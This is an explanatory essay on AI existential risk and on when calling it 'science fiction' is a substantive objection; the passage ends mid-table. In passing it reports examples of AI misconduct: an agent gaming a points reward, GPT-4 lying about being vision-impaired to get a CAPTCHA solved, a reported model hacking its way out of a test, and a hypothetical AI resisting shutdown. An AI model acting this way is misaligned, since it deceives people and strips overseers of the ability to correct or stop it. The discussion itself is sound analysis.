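# Calling AI existential risk science fiction or a stack of assumptions: when the objection has substance

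## The case for AI existential risk and the two ways of dismissing it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the concern in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In May 2023, hundreds of company heads, academics and other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

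Many people reject the idea that AI poses an existential risk, usually in one of two ways. Some call it science fiction, a fantasy or a hoax. Others object that it piles one assumption on another. To judge either objection, readers need to know the argument, which is fairly simple to state.

### The argument in plain words

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from the writings of Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. It begins with the claim that people owe their position on Earth far more to planning, invention and persuasion than to strength, and that AI systems may come to surpass them in these abilities. Nobody has built a superintelligence, the usual term for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. One possible route is recursive self-improvement, in which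 AI systems do AI research and each generation helps to build a better one. If this process ran fast, the gap between machines and people could open within a short time.

The next step concerns goals, meaning the outcomes a system's behaviour steadily works towards. The word doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Developers give systems goals through instructions and through rewards in training, but sometimes get something other than what they wanted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, describes a computer racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for points, expecting it to win the race. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points and never raced to the finish. In another test, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by hiring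 a human. The model told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision, although the researchers had not wanted it to lie. An AI system is called misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended.

The damage is slight in a computer game, but the argument becomes serious with what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources. His example is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips. Even without hatred of people or an instinct for survival, it would draw resources away from everything else and would have a reason to keep people from stopping it, because it couldn't make paper clips if it were switched off.

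Suppose people notice the fault only once the system is in use, and then try to switch it off or change its goal. They would succeed with a weak system and repair it like other software. But if the system plans and persuades better than they do and finds security holes faster, they might fail and might not get a second attempt, in which case they would lose control permanently.

Informed people dispute each of these steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has split a version of the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each.

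### Misuse, loss of control, and what counts as the end

The argument above is about loss of control, where no person intends the disaster. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish it from a second path to catastrophe, in which people use AI to do harm or cause an accident with it. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers had an AI system designed to find medicines generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known weapons. That danger requires a capable tool and a malicious user, but not superintelligence or a machine with its own goals.

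An objection to the loss-of-control argument can be mistaken for an objection to the misuse argument as well. "AI is only a tool, and people decide what it does" disputes loss of control, but it doesn't address the worry that people will use the tool to do harm. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, accepts that malign actors could wreak havoc with AI, perhaps even with its help in building bioweapons, but he rejects the story of machines that displace humanity. Other speakers distinguish the two dangers less carefully, and as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains, "doom" has become a catch-all for both.

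Extinction is also different from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but no longer decide what happens to them and cannot regain that power. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, distinguished the two in September 2026. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He expected the loss of control but called the deaths only possible, and he wrote "most" where others write "all". Showing that no machine could kill every human would therefore answer the claim about extinction but not the claim about control.

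Writers on both sides use these terms interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues found the AI executive Aidan Gomez, a critic, doing so with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the danger, doing so with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat". Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because the public discussion centres on extinction. In the philosophical literature, the term also covers permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia.

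### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on X. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He argued that AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

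Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Both men claimed less than many readers took from the posts. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that Coxon was talking about a future generation of systems, and Hubinger's figure was his own, not his employer's. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the laboratories' safety work is inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it is fake. He also complained that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor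 to move faster if they stop.

More senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed the difference this time to reach and the political moment. The resignation post had over 110 million views within about a day. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him.

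Many people were just as quick to take Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing. It came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at 2 trillion dollars. In his own defense, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

Estimates of this kind are informally called p(doom), and they do not all measure the same thing. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave another estimate later in the year, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes at length in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

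| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | not stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |
| Buck Shlegeris | "maybe 20%" | misalignment ends normal life for you, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | one year | Wennerberg |

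Only Hubinger and Hinton estimate the probability of extinction alone. Amodei's phrase is broad enough to include misuse, and the outcome Shlegeris describes does not have to be permanent.

### "Science fiction" and "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals"

President Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts on his Truth Social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared the warnings to those about climate change and to the investigations into his links with Russia. He also argued that the United States must not lose an AI race with China. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* adds that he has invested millions of dollars in shares of companies with AI projects.

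Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had been using the phrase "science fiction" all year. On a podcast in January he regretted the damage done by a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", though TechSpot notes he admitted that dismissing either side entirely would be "too simplistic". He was blunter in July, when he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) and warned policymakers against acting on a future that is "just not true — it's science fiction". By September he put the chance of AI doomsday at 0 percent, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* gives a fuller account, in which Huang was denying extinction by 2030, a date most headlines omitted,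 and granted that AI carries risks.

Some strong critics of the technology industry use similar language. Paris Marx, a left-wing writer on technology, calls the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype AI companies' products and play down more ordinary harms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in a passage that Ball quotes against building regulations "around a future fantasy", because "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Unlike Huang, who wants to spare the industry new rules, Stilgoe wants rules that constrain the technology companies are selling now.

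Academics also make the science fiction objection. Teresa Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* traces the industry's claims about superintelligence to novels and films, and its abstract includes the reminder that "fiction is not science". In a February opinion piece, Parra-Orlandoni (2026) writes that much of the panic "sounds like a bad sci-fi movie". She is criticising the idea that a machine will wake up and become conscious, but the argument about goals and control doesn't depend on that happening. Sceptics are not alone in making the comparison. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that treats the September alarm as hysteria, reproduces a clip in which Coxon describes the technology as "basically out of science fiction", meaning that it is dangerous.

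People who call the risk a stack of assumptions usually name at least some of them. Salon, a left-leaning American magazine with no sympathy for Trump's "hoax" posts, names two. The first is that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will develop into artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people in all domains. The second is that such a system could wipe out humanity. "It's wise to be skeptical of hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals", the article concludes. A milder form of the complaint predates the dispute. In July 2025, Brookings observed that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as "overblown and speculative".

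### Four claims inside one dismissal

A person who says "that's science fiction", or "that's a lot of ifs", may be making any of four claims:

- The idea has a suspect origin, in novels and films or in the sales departments of AI companies.
- It lacks evidence.
- It is improbable, because many things would all have to be true.
- It does not merit action, because other problems are more urgent or because acting would do more harm than good.

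The Salon article makes all four points within a page or so. It describes the warnings as "steeped in marketing lingo" and likens them to an investor pitch. It finds "no hard evidence" that language models will turn into anything godlike. It then raises the stacked hypotheticals, and towards the end it calls climate change the number one threat to humanity and says AI fears are crowding out "bigger and more imminent" dangers. Huang's July interview is nearly as mixed, and he used "It's science fiction" to cover three different objections. He suggested that some companies hope for regulations to their advantage, which is a point about origin. He objected to rules based on scenarios that have not materialised, which concerns evidence. He also thought that frightening people away from AI was the greater danger, which concerns action.

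People can hold one of these claims without the others. The Brookings commentary presents the argument about misaligned goals with some sympathy and says that building superintelligence before anyone makes progress on alignment would be "extremely risky". It also says that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement was about the systems of mid-2025, and by September 2026 Axios was reporting large gains in that ability. Because the commentary saw the existential risk as distant, it concluded that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms and face that risk later.

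## What makes an objection substantive

An objection is substantive if the speaker denies a stated premise or inference of the argument and gives a reason that other people can check. A stop-sign objection ends the inquiry, because the speaker neither identifies a faulty premise nor says what would change their mind. Either kind of objection can be about an idea's origin, evidence, probability or urgency, and the person making it may turn out to be right or wrong.

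### Clichés and stop signs

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, studied the indoctrination that Chinese Communists called thought reform. He found its language full of what he called the "thought-terminating cliché", a short, final-sounding phrase to which people reduce a complicated human problem, and with which they start and finish their analysis. One example was "bourgeois mentality", which people used to dismiss the wish for self-expression, the exploration of other ideas and the search for balance in political judgement. Lifton wrote that every group has some language of this kind, partly because shared phrases show who belongs. He thought totalitarian movements differed from other groups in the degree to which they used it.

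Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described something similar in an essay of 24 August 2007 (dated in *Seq Rerun Semantic Stopsigns*). He took the term "semantic stopsign" from Jonathan Wallace, who had applied it to the answer "God!" when people ask what caused the universe. Yudkowsky's own example was an acquaintance who answered every hard policy question about new technology with "Liberal democracy!" and never asked how well democracies had handled problems that difficult. Yudkowsky identified a stopsign by the speaker's failure to consider the obvious next question. He also warned readers not to use the idea as an all-purpose rebuttal, since no word is a stopsign in itself.

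That warning applies to some of the harsher sceptics. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The phrase is rude, but Marcus also gives the matter some thought. He defends Jacob Coxon against false stories about his career, and he separates what Coxon is in a position to know from what lies outside his expertise.

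### Attacking a claim and attacking its support

A person can object to a claim without giving any reason to think it false. The philosopher John Pollock gives an example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You no longer have a reason to believe Herbert, but you haven't learned that he is wrong, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock calls Simon's remark an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion.

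Rebutting and undercutting objections are both substantive. A proof that no machine can plan better than a human would rebut the usual argument for loss of control. Philip Ball (2026) offers an undercutting objection in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. If he is right, nobody should believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction merely because an Anthropic scientist does. But his objection doesn't affect the argument about goals and control, which doesn't depend on who makes it. Such an objection therefore matters more to readers who were relying on the experts than to those who were relying on the argument.

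*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) points out that these two categories omit some important ways of attacking an argument. An obvious one is to deny a premise, for instance by showing that some of the white birds were geese.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a substantive objection from a stop sign:

1. Which premise or inference does the speaker deny?
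2. Would the speaker's reason be absent, or at least less likely, if the risk were real?
3. What would change the speaker's mind?
4. Would the same reasoning have led people to dismiss dangers that proved real?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes clear which claim he rejects. In a passage quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, plus the expectation that later models will eventually pass humans. Readers can tell what the two disagree about, whichever side they take. The complaint that the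 risk "rests on assumptions" becomes just as specific once someone looks for the assumptions, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil did in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers.

Sounding like science fiction is a weak reason to dismiss AI risk. The blog post *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk* responds to a left-wing commentator who had dismissed the danger on that ground. It argues that any prediction about the future will sound like science fiction, as GPT-3 would have when the blogger's parents were children. If true and false forecasts both sound this way, the resemblance cannot help anyone tell them apart. A long run of increasingly capable AI systems that never pursued unintended goals would be a better reason for doubt, because this would be less likely if misalignment were a serious problem.

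According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They also named two developments that could change this, both of which anyone can watch for: militaries building AI models into the chain of decisions, or the models gaining unauthorised access.

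The philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives an example for the fourth question in *Big bang, low bar*. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol warned that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. "My God, Thiokol," the NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy replied. "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed and seven people died. Mulloy's reply did not address the rubber or the temperature, so he could have used it just as well against a foolish warning as a sound one. Price concedes that the AI case is less clear-cut, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted.

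The last test is easy to abuse because almost any rule for ignoring warnings would have missed some real danger. Using it fairly means also counting the false alarms that the rule would have correctly dismissed.

### "That is science fiction" as three arguments

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". "I think they're sci-fi", he said, and added that they appeal to a childish style of thinking and help AI companies recruit. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He also called them a wave of PR and a distraction from practical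 safety work. Remarks like these can stand for at least three arguments when the premises are written out.

The argument from origin runs:

1. Belief in an AI takeover has spread mainly through fiction and through companies that gain recruits, publicity or convenient regulation from it.
2. It would have spread in this way whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore the number of people who hold the belief, even inside the industry, is weak evidence for it.

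This is an undercutter, so a person could accept it in full and still think the risk high on other grounds. To conclude that the risk is not real, a speaker needs the further premise that nobody has any other reason to believe in it.

The argument from the missing path aims at the conclusion itself:

1. People will lose control to AI only if they build systems that can act against human interests and defeat attempts at containment.
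2. Nobody knows a path from present machine-learning methods to such systems.
3. When nobody knows a path to a technology, it is unlikely to arrive within a few decades.
4. Therefore loss of control within a few decades is unlikely.

An opinion piece in Undark, a science magazine, includes a version of the second premise, that there is "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word, sound or pixel to an AI that can form a hostile intent or escape all containment. New systems can prove this premise wrong, so its defenders have to keep checking it. The third premise needs historical evidence of how often technologies have arrived when experts saw no path to them. The piece also includes the question of why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", which is the argument from origin again and needs its own defence.

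Ng's remark about practical work suggests an argument from priorities:

1. Effort spent on extinction scenarios comes at the expense of practical problems, such as cybersecurity and better testing.
2. The same effort would prevent more harm if people spent it on the practical problems.
3. People should put their effort where it prevents the most harm.
4. Therefore they should work on the practical problems and not on extinction.

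None of these premises contradicts the claim that AI might end humanity. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent could accept all of them, for example because he thinks nobody yet knows how to reduce it. Insisting that the danger is large addresses the second premise but not the first, which is an empirical claim that researchers have examined.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

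Swoboda and colleagues collected objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews, rebuilt them as explicit premises and conclusions, and examined each premise. They did not attribute the reconstructed arguments to any one critic, because they wanted a plausible version of the reasoning more than an accurate record of one person's beliefs. Besides the distraction argument, they examined two arguments about premises: that human failings are the real source of danger, and that people will have many chances to intervene.

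The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, has two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harms AI does now, such as bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

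| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars | No evidence; ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry | Not established; money can support both kinds of work |
| Executives dominate policy debate | They are prominent, but many others also signed the 2023 extinction statement | Existing power and resources are a better explanation | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but it is common in other industries |
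| Companies steer discussion to the future | Limited evidence; Google's chief executive publicly called faulty image outputs "unacceptable" | Doubtful; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of restricting warnings to regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Doubtful; California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

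Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". The argument does lack evidence of causation, since critics often observe that two things happened together and assume that one caused the other. The paper's own evidence against the argument is thin, though. One apology from Google and one governor's decisions show that present harms still get attention, but not that they get as much as they would have without the concern about existential risk. The search trends and continued funding for AI ethics groups that the paper cites have the same weakness. Swoboda and colleagues also allow that *some* distraction is possible. If regulators care mainly about bias, for example, they may require companies to clean their training data, which might do nothing against existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute,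 which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. By the standard that sceptics apply to AI companies, that is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, but not to think it wrong.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

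The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. One result pointed towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest study.

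When Hoes announced the findings online, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but accepts the result, because any bias she had would have favored the opposite one.

The experiments bear on only part of the distraction argument. A participant can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation that funds one project must turn down another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the question as contested. It counts the experiments as evidence against the simple idea that frightening stories crowd out other concerns in people's minds, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez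 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes made a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Ng's first premise is thus unproven for the allocation of research effort, which matters most to him.

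### When a short dismissal is reasonable

Few people could apply the four tests to every alarming claim they hear. Somebody is always predicting a financial collapse, a deadly new contaminant or the end of the world, and such claims take far less time to make than to refute. A person who examined each one would have no time for anything else, and would reward whoever made the most of them. Ignoring most of them is sensible, even though it will sometimes be a mistake. A curt phrase may also not be meant as an argument. A commenter on *Personal examples of semantic stopsigns* observes that such expressions can simply signal that someone is leaving the conversation, which everyone is entitled to do.

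People may also start from a low probability without having studied the details. Someone might say, "Most predictions of the end of the world have failed, so I put this one below one in a thousand until I see an AI system that its makers cannot shut down." This dismissal is short but substantive, because the speaker gives a number, a reason and a condition for changing the number. A probability of exactly zero, such as Jensen Huang's, is different because no amount of evidence can raise it.

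Price would hold the sceptic to a stricter standard. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always count, anyone can halt anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. But the sceptic disputes those figures, so Price's answer works only for people who already give the experts' estimates some weight.

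Price's complaint is stronger against institutions that speak for others, because an editor who tells a scientific community to stop discussing a warning decides for more people than a reader who ignores it. In 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price argues that its editors could not have had the expertise to reject the concerns of leading AI researchers so confidently. The editors did give reasons, including the claim that doomsday talk fuels an arms race between nations, and those reasons deserve an answer.

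### Stop signs among those who warn

People who take the risk seriously end discussions in similar ways. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) compares sceptics with people who deny climate change and defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He reserves "AI Risk Deniers" for those who reject any concern, even about existing systems. He also grants that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. The same problem weakens his comparison with climate science. Elsewhere he attributes the consensus to the AI safety community, which people usually join because they are already worried.

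Yampolskiy also sorts sceptics by what is wrong with them. Some are not experts, some are experts in AI but not in AI safety, and some are "Ignorant of Literature", for which he sees "no excuse" given the books available. Each complaint may be a fair reason to doubt a particular critic's authority. But together they disqualify nearly everyone except the people who agree with him, and none is about an error in an objection. Stating an argument that a critic has overlooked is more useful than recommending a book. Sceptics have provoked some of this impatience with insults, and Yampolskiy's list of them includes "luddite", "paranoid" and "mental masturbation".

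The blogger who replied to Robinson mixes argument with insult. He sets out premises and asks the fair question "What evidence could convince him?", but he ends by calling Robinson's view as "ill informed and idiotic" as that of climate change deniers. Alexander is even angrier and accuses Pinker of dishonourable writing, but he answers Pinker's arguments first and keeps the accusation separate. People can also use technical labels to dismiss an argument without answering it. One such label is the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a probability.

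The reply that a superintelligence would find a way is a harder case. It may be sound against one particular obstacle, since a system that plans far better than people might well get round a safeguard they consider secure. But when a speaker gives the same reply to every obstacle, nothing could count against the claim. Yudkowsky admitted in his 2007 essay that the word "intelligence" had once been a stop sign for him. Coxon faced the same difficulty in September 2026, when he wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity.

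## "It is science fiction": what an idea's origin and shape can show

People who call AI risk science fiction often mean that the idea came from novels and films, or from companies that profit from it. Others mean that the scenarios are plotted like a screenplay, or that they sound absurd. These complaints need separate answers, because a forecast can be sober even if it began in a novel, and correct even if it sounds ridiculous.

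### Novels, films and the genetic fallacy

In Prospect, Philip Ball traces the fear of AI through earlier fiction. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a living being that turns on him. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains "The Book of the Machines", which warns that machines are evolving and may come to rule people. In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory-made workers called robots rebel and wipe out humanity. Ball thinks it is a short step from Čapek's robots to Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

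The West Coast Stat Views blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) discusses a story that Arthur C. Clarke published in *Playboy* in January 1965. The blogger considers it an early example of a popular trope in which a sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes superintelligent and immediately acquires vengefulness, a need to dominate and a survival instinct. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Grba writes that science fiction borrows from research and has also inspired several generations of scientists and engineers. He says it can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because its writers produce drama for a popular audience.

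Even if this history is entirely correct, anyone who concludes from it that the danger is unreal commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory.

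An idea's origin does matter when it is someone's only reason for believing the idea, and pointing it out is then an undercutting objection in Pollock's sense. Someone who expects an AI takeover because films have made it familiar should stop expecting it or find better reasons. The argument about goals and control does not depend on the films, and unlike Clarke's trope, it does not assume that an AI has a survival instinct.

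Besides discussing the idea's origins, Grba raises two objections to Bostrom's premises. He says Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously plausible without explaining how it would emerge, although Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes. He also sees no reason why software with a predefined goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This second objection doesn't address Bostrom's claim, which is that power would be useful as a means to almost any purpose. Both objections are still substantive, and readers can assess them without knowing what Grba or Bostrom has read.

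### Who gains from the warning

The other suspect origin is commercial. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubts that the industry's account of its own future is trustworthy. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that the people who warn most loudly about these systems are building them.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains how a warning could help a company. A business that wants a trillion-dollar valuation must appear to own an enormously powerful technology, and nothing seems more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applies the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour adds that the danger gives companies a reason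 to keep building, since less scrupulous people will get there first if conscientious ones stop.

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has also studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies advertising AI to the public thus seem to prefer emphasizing its convenience over its danger, though investors and prospective employees may respond to a different pitch.

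Seymour, Serazio and Ball all accept that people who give the warnings can be sincere, and Serazio grants that the risks may be real as well as good for business. This limits what a commercial motive can prove, since a true warning could raise a company's value as much as a false one.

Self-interest can also lead people to play down danger. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He contrasts this manufactured doubt with the AI industry's habit of flooding the discussion with future dangers. But some of the industry's leaders do spread doubt. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips AI systems run on, says the danger is zero. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its share offering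 should also discount Huang's reassurance, since he has a financial interest too.

It is fair to discount a claim for its source when people have only the speaker's word for it. Ball complains that nobody asked how Evan Hubinger had arrived at his figure, which money or workplace culture could have distorted without his noticing. Ball also says that when CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI might end humanity, Coxon pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked its way out of a test. Ball remarks that he himself could have made up that story without inside knowledge. If so, readers can judge it without trusting Coxon.

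Money is also a poor explanation for some of the older warnings. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell list the computing and AI pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to the risk. All four did so long before companies were selling chatbots. Dafoe and Russell were replying to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had disputed Bostrom's use of expert surveys and quoted an anonymous colleague comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for the comparison but continued to defend his own survey, which was the substantive part of the dispute.

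One of the objections in Seymour's article does not depend on AI companies having a profit motive. He argues that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and that it is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life and no active existence between uses. He says researchers describe its regular behaviour as a goal for convenience, then treat that description as a cause that could generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

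One reply is that the argument uses "goal" only in a thin sense that fits even a thermostat, which has no desires but still returns a room to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Seymour's point about persistence is harder to dismiss, because a system that starts afresh with every use could not easily carry out a long plan against its owners. How far that is true of a particular AI system depends on the memory and tools that developers attach to the model, which people can check.

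*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise calls the existential-risk thesis primarily an "ideological distraction", but it also compares each link of the argument with the record of 2023 to 2025. It reports no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that people could not correct. Readers can check these findings against new evidence, and the first already needs rechecking after the gains of 2026, but they cannot check the charge of ideology in the same way. One sceptical commentary on the September dispute, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, cautions that "they're just trying to scare us" is too easy a conclusion for people who already distrust the industry.

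### Scenarios that resemble film plots

Timothy B. Lee argues in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024) that many AI doom scenarios are simple in the way films are, unlike real history. His example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about Turing's wartime codebreaking. In the film, Turing has an insight in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes in less than three minutes. The real codebreakers refined their methods over months, and thousands of people worked with them. Lee still calls it silly to dismiss an idea just because it sounds like science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

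Lee finds four such conventions in stories of AI doom:

| Film convention | Its form in AI scenarios | Lee's objection |
|---|---|---|
| One moment changes everything | An AI system reaches general intelligence and quickly redesigns itself into a superintelligence | Companies already use AI to build AI, and each generation makes the next a little easier |
| One extraordinary character decides the outcome | The first superintelligence takes control of the world | Companies run many copies for many customers, who could use theirs for defence |
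| Machines are people | AI systems develop ambition and long-term goals of their own | Useful systems can handle tactics while humans keep the strategic decisions |
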